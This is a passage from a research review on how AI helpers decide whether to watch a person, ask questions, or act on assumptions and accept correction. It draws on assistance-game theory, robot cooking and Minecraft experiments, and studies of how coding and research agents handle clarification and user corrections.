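- **Distant stations more likely.** The new method did about as well as the simpler rules when mentioning stations was free, and much better as the fee rose.
- **All stations equally likely.** It again matched the simpler rules at no fee. Its lead over the probability-and-price rule was statistically significant only when the fee exceeded 0.4.
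- **Nearby stations more likely.** Two of the simpler rules did slightly better at no fee. As the fee rose, only the new method consistently beat never asking.

The last case is the best evidence for watching first. A worker heading for a nearby station reveals its goal within a few steps, and a fetcher that never asked did so well that the method could gain only a little by asking.

The strategy doesn't always wait longer before asking, though. With no fee and distant stations more likely, it asked more questions in the early steps than two of the simpler rules, because it aimed to identify the station efficiently overall and not just to choose the next move. When the fee rose from 0 to 0.5, it asked 23% fewer questions in total.

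All of these workers were programs that followed shortest routes, exactly as the fetcher expected. Macke and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation requires knowing exactly how the teammate would act for each goal. It also took several hours per layout, although the fetcher can do most of it in advance.

### Combining actions with words

A kitchen robot can't list every dish a person might have in mind. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes BALI, a system built for this situation. The person states a loose preference, such as "I want a quick Italian dinner", and starts cooking, taking turns with the robot. After each of the person's actions, a language model updates a list of plausible dishes and scores how well each fits the preference and the actions so far. The robot looks a few turns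 ahead and chooses an action that would help with the likely dishes.

BALI charges more for a question soon after the last one. With Δt as the time since the previous question, the cost is

C = C_max − (C_max − C_min) · Δt / T, while Δt is less than T

C = C_min, once Δt reaches T

The robot asks a question when H > C · log n, where H is the entropy of its belief and n is the number of plausible dishes. H is at most log n, so C is the fraction of the maximum uncertainty, from 0 to 1, above which the robot asks.

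Suppose the threshold C falls steadily from 1 to 0.4 over the six turns after a question, and the robot gives one dish a probability of 70% and three others 10% each. Its uncertainty is 0.68 on this scale. Three turns after the question, C is 0.7, so the robot keeps watching. One turn later, C is 0.6, so the robot asks, unless the person has by then done something that makes the question unnecessary.

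The robot picks the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. "Warm or chilled?" is a good question if the candidates are oatmeal and a parfait. But the robot decides whether to ask based on its total uncertainty, not on how much an answer would reduce it or whether the next action depends on the answer. BALI may therefore ask which sauce the person wants when the next step is to boil water either way, a question the zone of querying would rule out.

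The rising penalty has a precedent in CommPlan, a 2020 system that Unhelkar, Li and Shah describe in *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*. The penalty for sending a message was 15 immediately after the previous one and fell to 1 after three seconds. Their model also allowed for unanswered questions and misheard replies. Fifteen people made sandwiches while a robot poured juice in the same workspace. Teams took 88 seconds on average with CommPlan, 95 with a silent robot and 99 with a robot that followed hand-written rules for speaking. CommPlan spoke slightly more often than the rule-following robot, so its advantage over that robot came from choosing better messages and moments. Those messages included announcements and requests as well as questions, so the result is weak evidence about questions alone.

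Ghose and colleagues tested BALI in 967 simulated cooking sessions, in which a simulated person made one of 30 recipes that were not stored in the robot's memory. They compared BALI with a robot that used only the person's actions and with GOOD, an earlier method that infers goals from dialogue alone.

| Robot | Extra steps per session | Top guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 11.8 | 50% |
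| Words only (GOOD) | 13.4 | 57% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 58% |
| BALI with questions, small language model | 4.1 | 75% |
| BALI with questions, large language model | 3.1 | 79% |

BALI asked roughly two questions per session. Most of the fall in extra steps came before it asked anything, but much of this may be due to better planning rather than to watching, because BALI looks ahead when it chooses actions and GOOD does not. Without questions, BALI's top guess was right barely more often than GOOD's. Asking the two questions helped BALI identify the dish far more than combining actions with words did.

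Watching worked much better when the robot knew the possible recipes and many ways of cooking each one. BALI then took only 0.12 extra steps per session when it asked no questions, and none when it asked an average of 1.2. This fits the shortest-route model, in which watching works because the agent knows how a person with each goal would behave. But this robot had 10,000 example action sequences for every recipe, which a robot in someone's home would rarely have.

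The trials with a physical robot were too few to add much evidence. Three members of the research group took part, and they said what they were doing so that the robot wouldn't have to recognise their actions. In one trial, the vegetables fetched so far fitted several dishes, so the robot asked whether the person would use the pan or the bowl. The answer pointed to a salad, and the robot's only mistake was to pour oil into the bowl.

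An agent can also act so that watching the person tells it more about their goal. Pancakes and muffins share their first steps, so watching someone mix batter reveals little about which they are making. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that steers the task towards points where different goals call for different next actions. For example, it could finish the batter quickly so that the person has to reach for either a pan or a muffin tin. The robot scores each state by how much the predicted actions differ between each pair of goals, and balances that score against progress on the task. In simulations of cooking and hide-and-seek, it identified goals earlier and more accurately than the methods it was compared with. The approach spares the person a question, but it still needs a list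 of possible goals and a good model of how people pursue them.

### When people do not move as the model expects

Suriadinata, Macke and colleagues (2021), in *Reasoning about Human Behavior in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, had 45 people play the worker in the tool-fetching task. In 14 of the layouts, the worker could take a shortest route that was also legible, meaning that it revealed the station as early as possible. People took a shortest route in 540 of the 630 runs in these layouts, but only 151 of those routes were also legible. Another 11 runs were legible but longer than necessary, and 79 were neither. Telling people that the fetcher had to infer their goal, and offering a bonus for using fewer steps, did not make their routes more legible, but explicitly telling them to reveal the goal early did.

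These results are compatible with the method, which doesn't assume that people try to be clear. An illegible route usually reveals the station a little later, and the expected divergence point allows for that. But the method does assume that people choose at random among shortest routes, and this can make its estimates wrong. A person at (4, 3) who likes to walk straight ahead before turning will always reveal the northern goal on the fifth step, rather than on the third, which is the average under random choice. The fetcher would then undervalue questions and wait too long.

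People also take wrong steps. *Quantifying Human Rationality in Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Hanina, Mirsky and colleagues, 2022) analysed the same experiment square by square. People always or almost always chose a best move in about 60% of the 399 situations they reached, and almost never did in about 10%. These figures make people look more erratic than they were, because many of the squares where people chose badly were reached by only one person, who was already off course.

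A fetcher can allow for a worker's wrong steps by lowering a station's probability without setting it to zero. The fetcher in Suriadinata and colleagues' experiment multiplied a station's probability by 0.05 after a step that didn't fit it, and treated a station as the goal once all the others fell below 5%. If two stations are equally likely and the worker takes one wrong step, the true station drops to about 4.8%, so the fetcher commits to the wrong tool. If the next step fits only the true station, the odds return to even and the fetcher stops to wait, but it may already have walked the wrong way.

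Hanina and colleagues propose a gentler model, in which a person chooses action a in state s with probability

P(a | s) = exp(λ_s · u(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(λ_s · u(s, a′))

where u(s, a) measures how good the action is. If λ_s is 0, the person moves at random, and as it grows they come closer to always choosing the best move. Where λ_s is low, a single step is weak evidence and the fetcher should keep several stations in mind for longer. That makes watching slower and questions more valuable. Hanina and colleagues had not yet put the model into a working helper, so it remains unclear how much it would improve the timing of questions.

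### When there is nothing to watch

A person who types "book a flight to London" and then turns to something else gives the agent no actions to learn from. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tests a similar situation. A language model receives written descriptions of a task and a plan for it, along with a statement that the robot has only some of the person's goals. The model must write questions to uncover the rest. A second language model, given all the goals, answers the questions.

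Such a person never reveals the goal through behaviour, so the zone of information lasts until the task ends. The zone of querying is then the same as the zone of branching. The agent can still postpone a question until its next action depends on the answer, but it learns nothing about the person by waiting.

Several systems from 2026 record the user's screen so that software agents can watch what the user does. *ProAgentBench* (2026) tests agents that monitor screenshots, decide whether the user needs help and infer what kind. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes an assistant that reads screenshots in groups of ten and works out which tasks the user spent time on over the past day. *Deep Personalization* (2026) instructs its assistant to offer help only when the benefit clearly outweighs the disruption.

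Screen recordings are weaker evidence of a person's goal than a worker's route, because one action on a computer can serve many purposes. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers a person's long-term goals from screenshots but lets the person edit them, and uses the corrections in later inferences. Recordings also help least with tasks that people hand over completely. When a traveller asks an agent to compare flights, the agent never sees the hour of comparing that would probably have shown whether they would accept a layover.

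## The case for relying on the person to teach as well as answer

Besides walking to the station and answering questions, a worker who realises that the fetcher is guessing can turn early to show where they are going, point at the right toolbox, or call out the station number. On this view, the agent should plan on getting such help. The person wants the task to go well and is the only one who knows the goal, so it makes sense for them to help communicate it.

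This view rests on the theory of assistance games. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped develop the theory, explained on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021) that the person and the helper have the same goal and differ mainly in what they know. Neither gains by misleading the other, so the difficulty is communication rather than conflicting interests.

### The rules of the game

The standard definition comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The tool-fetching task fits it well.

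| Element | Meaning | In the tool-fetching task |
|---|---|---|
| S | The states of the world, which both players see | Where the worker, fetcher and tools are |
| A_H and A_R | The actions open to the person and to the helper | Moves and answers for the worker; moves, questions and picking up tools for the fetcher |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The rules of the grid |
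| Θ | The possible reward parameters; only the person sees the true one, θ | The stations |
| R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) | The reward both players receive | A penalty for every step until the job is done |
| P₀ | The prior probability of each starting state and θ, which both players know | The layout and how likely each station is |
| γ | A discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less | How much delay matters |

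At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and see what the other did. Each follows a policy:

π_H: (history, θ) → a_H

π_R: history → a_R

The history contains every state and action so far. The best pair of policies maximises the expected total reward,

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · R(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ) ]

The helper's policy does not take the goal θ as an input, so the goal can affect the helper's behaviour only through the person's actions. How the person chooses those actions therefore matters a great deal.

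Fern and colleagues modelled helpers of this kind in 2014 as hidden-goal Markov decision processes. In their model, the goal is an unobserved part of the state, and the person is part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later made the person a second decision-maker, who can choose an action partly for what the helper will learn from it. Both models assume that the person knows the goal, whereas Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study people who are still finding out what they want.

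Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named their 2016 framework cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, after a family of methods that infer a person's reward by watching them and assuming that they pursue it efficiently. They point out that efficient behaviour is often poor teaching. Someone who makes a quick cup of coffee in front of a robot doesn't show it where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain these things, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

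### A small sacrifice that reveals the goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about making office supplies to illustrate the value of teaching. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The helper sees this choice, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

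Suppose the helper assumes that the person makes whatever they value most. If it sees two staples, it infers that θ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it infers that the person values the two equally, so it makes 50 of each.

Now take a person with θ = 0.49, who slightly prefers staples.

| Person makes | Helper then makes | Value of the person's items | Value of the helper's items | Total |
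|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 1.02 | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 1.00 | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 by making one of each, and the team gains 4.08. One of each is the better choice whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. The helper's replies are still best once it knows that the person behaves this way, so neither player has a reason to change. This proves that acting as an expert would when working alone isn't always the person's best policy.

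The game is also good evidence that the helper should watch what the person does. If the helper ignored what the person made, the team would average 51.5 points over all values of θ. When the person acts normally, without trying to teach, and the helper learns from it, the average rises to 69. Deliberate teaching changes what the person does in just 11% of cases, so it adds only another 0.27 points, though that is nearly all there was left to gain.

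More broadly, teaching helps when an efficient demonstration leaves a lot out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a grid where some areas were worth more than others. A simulated person steered a robot for half the time, and the robot then continued alone from a random position. An efficient demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. An instructive one visited other valuable areas too. Across 500 random sets of values, the instructive demonstrations left the robot with a better estimate of the rewards and better behaviour afterwards. They worked best when the robot expected the person to be somewhat imperfect. If it expected perfection, many different rewards predicted the same path in its model, so the person could not show it which one was right.

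### Questions as ordinary moves

In an assistance game, asking a question is an ordinary action for the helper, and answering it is an ordinary action for the person. The penalty for interrupting the person is either part of the shared reward or just the delay. If the person always answers truthfully, the helper's best policy follows the value-of-information rule, counting all later steps, including later questions and anything the person may reveal unprompted.

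*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) explains the advantage of combining learning and acting. A reward-learning system first collects feedback to estimate what the person wants, then acts on the estimate. An assistant uses a single policy for both, so it can begin with work that is useful under every likely goal and ask once the answer starts to matter. The fetcher does the same when it waits for the zone of querying before it asks.

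Helpers can also learn to ask questions without anyone programming them to. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained pairs of agents, a principal and an assistant, to collect objects on small grids. Only the principal knew which of two kinds of object to collect. Both gained a point for each right object and lost one for each wrong one. They could communicate only by moving.

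What the pairs learned depended on the conditions:

- **The principal pays to move.** Both agents could see the whole grid, and each of the principal's moves lost them 0.4 points. The principal made a brief move or stayed still, and the assistant inferred the target from that. The pair averaged 3.6 points, against 1.2 for a principal working alone and 4.0 when the assistant also knew the target.
- **Both agents see only nearby squares.** The assistant walked beside the principal until one of its moves gave the target away, and then went off to collect objects itself.
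- **The assistant sometimes knows already.** In half the games, the assistant could see whether the single object was a target. The principal couldn't tell which half it was in. An assistant that didn't know moved into the principal's view, which served as a question. The principal then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step towards it only if the assistant should collect it.

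The last result fits the earlier point that a person who can't see what the agent already knows has reason to wait for a question. When the principal could be sure that the assistant didn't have the information, it provided it without being asked. However, the grids also differed in other ways, and the questioning experiment had only eight possible tasks, all of which the agents had seen in training. The experiment shows that asking can emerge from a shared reward, but it is little evidence of how often that would happen in richer settings.

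### A helper for building houses

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with around ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger one, set in Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person can see the plan. The building area is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, each one of ten types, including air, and there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

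PPO, a standard training method, did badly. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the plan places mostly wrong blocks, so with PPO it learned to build almost nothing. Even the best tuned version contributed only 7% of the house.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. Their method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, and works as follows:

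1. A neural network reads the history and predicts which type of block belongs in each position, what the person will do next, which actions look promising for the assistant, and how much reward is still to come.
2. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate many possible continuations. It scores each simulated action by its average reward under the predicted plans.
3. It takes the action that the search favours.
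4. After a batch of games, training corrects the network's predictions against the real plans, the person's real actions and the rewards, and moves its suggested actions closer to those the search chose.

With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158.

The team then tested AssistanceZero with 16 people. Each built the same house five times: once for practice, then, in varying orders, alone, with AssistanceZero, with a human expert, and with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two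 of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

This is the strongest evidence that an assistant trained in this way can help real people, but it is only indirect evidence for teaching. The players couldn't talk, so the assistant couldn't ask questions in words. AssistanceZero also trains only the helper, against a fixed model of how people build, and doesn't work out how the person should teach. People may still have taught it a little by breaking a wrong block and expecting it to learn from the correction.

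Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using the same approach for chatbots, though they have not yet tried it. The messages would be the actions, one language model would play a person with a task in mind, and another would judge whether the conversation had accomplished the task. They argue that current training discourages clarifying questions because it rewards individual replies that people rate highly. An assistant that was rewarded at the end of the conversation would have a reason to ask.

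### What researchers have proved

Two papers from July 2026 give mathematical guarantees for different versions of the game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) is about a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly without a common language. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. They have to work out together what each action should signal.

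The researchers measure success by assistance regret:

regret = α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward received)

The paper's algorithms run in a reasonable time, and their average regret per round shrinks towards zero when measured against a fraction α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of policies would earn. If that pair would earn 0.9 per round, the players are guaranteed an average of about 0.57 in the long run. Total regret grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, or as T^(1/2) if the players agree beforehand on how sequences of the person's actions map to policies for the assistant. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, average regret is about 0.1 per round without the agreement and 0.01 with it. The paper also proves that if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher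 percentage in every game.

The proof requires the person to run an algorithm too. In each round, they use their past preferences to calculate a good pair of policies, one for themselves and one for the assistant, and then follow their own. Their policy seldom changes, so the assistant has time to learn what each of their actions means. The assistant must also see the reward after every round. The person's preferences can change over time, but not in response to what the assistant does. People don't teach by running optimisation algorithms, but it seems sensible for any teacher to change their signals rarely.

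*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* examines when a single action is enough to convey the goal. In its main example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. They have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the person going first. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

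Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2 and the person puts a block at the side. A robot that takes actions literally assumes that the person is building as if alone. Someone who wanted the wide shape would certainly have chosen the side, and someone who wanted the tall one would have done so half the time. By Bayes' rule,

P(wide | side) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

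The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts its block on top. If the person put the first block on top instead, that would only raise the tall shape's probability. In this example, a person who wants the wide shape can't get it, however rationally they act, if the robot's initial probability for that shape is below 1/3. The paper calls this limit an inference ceiling.

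A person who thinks about how the robot will interpret them can break the tie. If they want the tall shape, starting on top is safer, because nobody who wanted the wide shape would do that. A robot that expects this reasoning can be certain that a first block on top means tall and a first block at the side means wide. Starting on top takes no extra work, since the tall shape uses the same two blocks in either order.

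The paper proves that this one round of reasoning yields the best possible pair of policies in what it calls action-separable games, where every goal has at least one action that points to it alone and sacrifices nothing. The office-supplies game is not action-separable, because a person with θ = 0.49 had to give up a little to be understood. A short algorithm checks whether a game qualifies. The proof also assumes that both players know the robot's initial belief and that the person is perfectly rational. The paper tests its method only by calculation in the block example, without human participants.

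### Whether the games are too hard to solve

Planning for two players who know different things is extremely hard in general. Assistance games are easier because the only private information is the person's goal, θ, which stays fixed during the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an optimal helper needs only the current state and its belief about θ. They also showed how to turn the game into a planning problem for one imaginary coordinator who can't see θ.

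The coordinator still has a huge number of options, because at each step it must specify what the person would do under every possible goal. With five actions and ten goals, there are 5^10, or nearly ten million, possible rules for the person alone. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor without losing the optimal solution. The method works because the person already knows everything relevant and can work out their best action separately for each goal. In the larger games that could then be solved, the simulated person taught and the robot interpreted the actions as teaching.

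Even so, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes this improved method as too slow for a robot that has to plan while it works. Each later method has a limitation. AssistanceZero handles an enormous number of goals but offers no guarantees, the repeated-game algorithms guarantee only 63% of the best reward, and the one-round method is exact but works only for a narrow class of games. For a designer who just wants a useful helper, AssistanceZero largely resolves the objection, at least where a simulator and plenty of example goals are available.

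### Whether people teach as the model expects

An optimal pair of policies helps little if the person doesn't follow their half. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program people to follow a policy. In the tool-fetching experiment with human workers, people rarely revealed their station early until the researchers told them to. So most people can probably teach a robot through their movements, but they don't do it by default.

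A helper trained with an artificial partner may also learn habits that people don't share. Woodward and colleagues paired ten people with trained assistants in a game of collecting lemons or plums. The people averaged 4.2 points with an assistant and 3.8 alone. But in 12% of games, the assistant misunderstood the goal and collected only the wrong fruit. In the remaining games, people and their assistants scored as well as pairs of trained agents, so these misunderstandings accounted for the whole shortfall relative to those pairs.

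One remedy is to learn from data how people behave. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several simulated people for training their assistant. After ten minutes, real people had finished 80% of a house. Simulated people that planned efficiently had finished at least 99% and predicted human actions poorly, while those that only imitated people had finished 41% or less. A combination of imitation and planning reached 75%, predicted human actions well and produced the best assistants. It needed recordings of only five people, but a model of how people build houses won't predict how they book flights.

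A helper can also learn the person's biases. *Zero-shot assistance in sequential decision problems* (2023) describes an assistant that starts without knowing the person's goal or biases and keeps a belief about both. This makes it less likely to mistake a bias for a preference, but it has more to infer from the same behaviour. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues avoid inferring the goal by having their assistant try to increase the person's control over their surroundings, so that the person can reach whatever goal they have.

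*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* offers a bolder reply. A robot that expects teaching responds more strongly to what people do, so it gives them more control even if they didn't set out to teach. This is true of someone who wants the wide shape in the block example, but the benefit comes at the expense of those who want the tall one. If they act as if alone, they start at the side half the time, and the robot wrongly concludes that they want the wide shape. With the robot's initial probability for the wide shape at 0.2, and assuming that this is accurate, the average scores out of 2 are:

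| Robot | Person who teaches | Person who acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Takes actions literally | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Expects teaching | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The robot that expects teaching does better here only if more than half of people teach. If one person in a hundred wanted the wide shape, nearly everyone would have to teach for it to do better. A designer might still prefer this robot, because a person who has learned how to signal their goal can use it to achieve any goal. But for untrained users with common goals, the literal robot is the safer choice, and a robot that can ask "wide or tall?" may well be better than either.

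People seem willing to put effort into teaching when they see it as their job. In two experiments in *Ask or Tell* (2020), participants taught a student to build a tower of coloured blocks, and could either give instructions or ask questions to check what the student knew. They favoured questions more than an optimal teaching program did, even at an economic cost to themselves. An agent could save its teacher some of that effort by saying what it currently believes without being asked, for example "I think you want the tall shape".

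## The case for acting on an assumption and letting the person correct it

An agent that says "I think you want the tall shape" can place the next block without waiting for a reply and let the person object. On this view, an agent that lacks a detail should choose the most sensible value, state its choice and carry on. Someone who asks for a flight to London would quickly get a shortlist, with a note that the agent had assumed hand luggage only. If they have a suitcase, they could say so.

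Acting on assumptions is most attractive when a request leaves out many small details. Suppose a trip involves ten unstated details and the agent guesses each one correctly 90% of the time. If the agent drafts an itinerary from its guesses, the traveller has one detail to correct on average, instead of ten questions to answer before seeing a draft. The agent can also keep working while the traveller is in a meeting, whereas an unanswered question could hold it up for hours.

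### Why correcting can be easier than specifying

Some preferences become clear only when the person sees a concrete option, as with the traveller and the fare that included checked luggage. A draft gives the person one to react to. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (2011) recommends showing shoppers examples and inviting them to criticise, for instance by asking for the same thing but cheaper.

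Criticism also works when the person can't state a preference as a number. *Critiquing-based Modeling of Subjective Preferences* (2021) gives the example of a ringtone for an office. Few people could name the right volume in advance, but after hearing a ringtone they can say whether it was too quiet to notice or too loud to be discreet. The designer then knows which way to adjust the volume but not how far, so finding the right level may take several rounds.

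*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that people often leave out what seems obvious to them. The agent can recover an omitted requirement with a question only if it thinks to ask, but a draft can expose one that neither partner had thought to mention.

But a person may approve a draft because it reads well, even when its content is poor. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which examines how people's stated priorities relate to their ratings of AI responses, notes that an easily read message makes a better impression whatever its substance. Checking a long report or a thousand lines of code is also far more work than listening to a ringtone.

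### When a wrong guess costs less than a question

A simple calculation shows what the approach needs. Let p be the probability that the agent's assumption is right. If it is wrong, the person notices with probability d, and putting it right costs k, which covers the wasted work and the effort of explaining. If nobody notices, the loss is L. The expected cost of acting on the assumption is then

(1 − p) · [d · k + (1 − d) · L]

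The agent should act on its assumption if the expected burden of correcting it, given the chance that it is wrong, is less than the burden of interrupting the person with a question. This rule assumes that the person would answer the question correctly and would look at the result anyway.

In the earlier example, the fetcher gave station A a probability of 0.6, bringing the wrong tool lost 10 points, and asking a question lost 1.5. Suppose the worker can now send the fetcher back for the other tool at a loss of 2 points, but may not notice a mistake because the tools look alike.

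| Chance that the worker notices | Cost of a correction | Expected cost of guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0.8 | Guess |
| 80% | 2 | 1.44 | Guess, but only just |
| 50% | 2 | 2.4 | Ask |
| 100% | 10 (too late to swap) | 4 | Ask |

k stays low when attempts take little effort and actions are reversible, and d stays high when assumptions are visible and the person checks the result. The fetcher needs all of these conditions, because even when a swap is easy, guessing is better than asking only if the worker would notice at least 78% of mistakes. The formula also leaves out the effort of checking. Searching a result for hidden assumptions may take more of the person's attention than answering a question would have.

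### How people correct a coding agent

Programming nearly meets these conditions, because developers can test code, compare versions and undo most changes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of millions of interactions to study how people supervise agents, including Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval for each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned off this requirement completely in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. So people seem to move from approving every step to letting the agent run and intervening when something goes wrong. Some of the change may have other causes, such as experienced users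 attempting harder tasks.

Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic found that it asked more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches, while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Of people's interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction. Claude itself classified these reasons, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

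An independent dataset shows the opposite pattern, with users interrupting the agent more often than it asked for clarification. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The users in the two studies differ, so it is unclear which pattern is more typical.

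Both numbers are much smaller than the roughly 46% of prompts after which users pushed back by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. People mostly waited for the agent to finish and then objected, as proponents of this view recommend. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into the developers' saved versions, so the waste was considerable. That waste may be worth accepting to avoid having to specify everything, but we can't tell from the dataset how much of it a question would have prevented.

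*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, some of them from an earlier release of the same dataset, and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In a typical misunderstanding, a developer asked for pagination, meaning separate numbered pages, and the agent built a page that scrolls forever. In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust. Just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse.

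These figures favour acting first, but they depend on developers noticing mistakes. Of the fixes visible in the conversations, 91.5% came only after the developer pushed back, and 3% were agents correcting themselves. The method also counts only mistakes that a developer noticed and complained about, so the number of wrong assumptions that went unnoticed is unknown. Still, asking more questions would have prevented only a minority of these episodes. An unclear or incomplete instruction contributed to 15% of them, while in 36% the agent failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received.

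### What corrections add to the result

The approach also needs an agent that uses corrections well. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, on travel planning with a simulated user. The agent could ask questions, draft a plan and revise it, for up to 30 rounds. Each plan received a score from 0 to 1 for satisfying common sense and the user's constraints.

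| Model | Agent working alone | First draft with the user | Final plan with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.617 | 0.643 | 0.672 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.572 | 0.396 | 0.441 |
| GPT-4o | 0.518 | 0.483 | 0.479 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.482 | 0.498 | 0.496 |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 gained clearly from the user's involvement. Shen and colleagues also tested a version of the agent that first decided whether to involve the user. This change raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final score to 0.637 but made little difference to the other models. Across both versions, the final plan was slightly worse than the first draft in five of the eight cases. Improvement generally stopped after about five rounds, and agents working with the user were more likely to get stuck repeating the same actions.

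These results weaken the claim that a rough draft is good enough because the person can fix it. But they come from one kind of task, with a simulated user and models released in 2024 and 2025, so they provide little evidence about how well current agents revise their work.

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, studied corrections that arrive while the agent is still working. They rewrote 165 web tasks so the first request was incomplete, mistaken or too restrictive. The user then added, revised or withdrew a requirement about 60% of the way through. When the user sent a message supplying a missing requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks, compared with 13% without it. It also took one fewer action on average, which suggests it built on its earlier work instead of starting again. The weakest model, Mistral Large 3, completed fewer than a quarter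 of the tasks even with the message.

Models were worse at using several corrections than one. In tasks that spread the necessary information over three messages, Opus 4.5 succeeded 21% of the time after one message and 42% after all three. Mistral Large 3 rose only from 12% to 14%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly worse after three messages than after two.

Changing an assumption midway is difficult, as one failure shows. An agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the journey started at a place called Randyland. The agent left the old starting point in the map's search form, so it reported times for the wrong journey. Even after an agent acknowledges a correction, the old assumption can remain in forms, files and intermediate results, and the agent has to correct it in each place.

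The test doesn't show whether a late correction works as well as an early answer, because the comparison runs never received the information. The test also favors the approach, since the simulated user always noticed the problem and spoke up.

### Assumptions that nobody notices

An agent can state an assumption only if it knows it is making one, and benchmarks of the questions agents fail to ask suggest that they often don't know. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined this in three research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. The study first compared researchers' initial questions with their final versions. The initial questions tended to lack scope (such as a period or a group of patients), precise technical terms, or preferences about the answer.

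Wen and colleagues then removed these details from complete questions in three benchmarks and sorted the agents' replies by whether the agent asked for clarification instead of answering, stated an assumption and answered, or answered without noticing the gap. The table gives the range across the benchmarks when all the details were missing.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Did not notice |
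|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

When details were missing, the agents' scores for covering what the user wanted fell by 26% to 65%. In the two agents whose citations the researchers checked, the share of sources that supported the text did not change significantly. A report could therefore look just as well supported while answering a different question.

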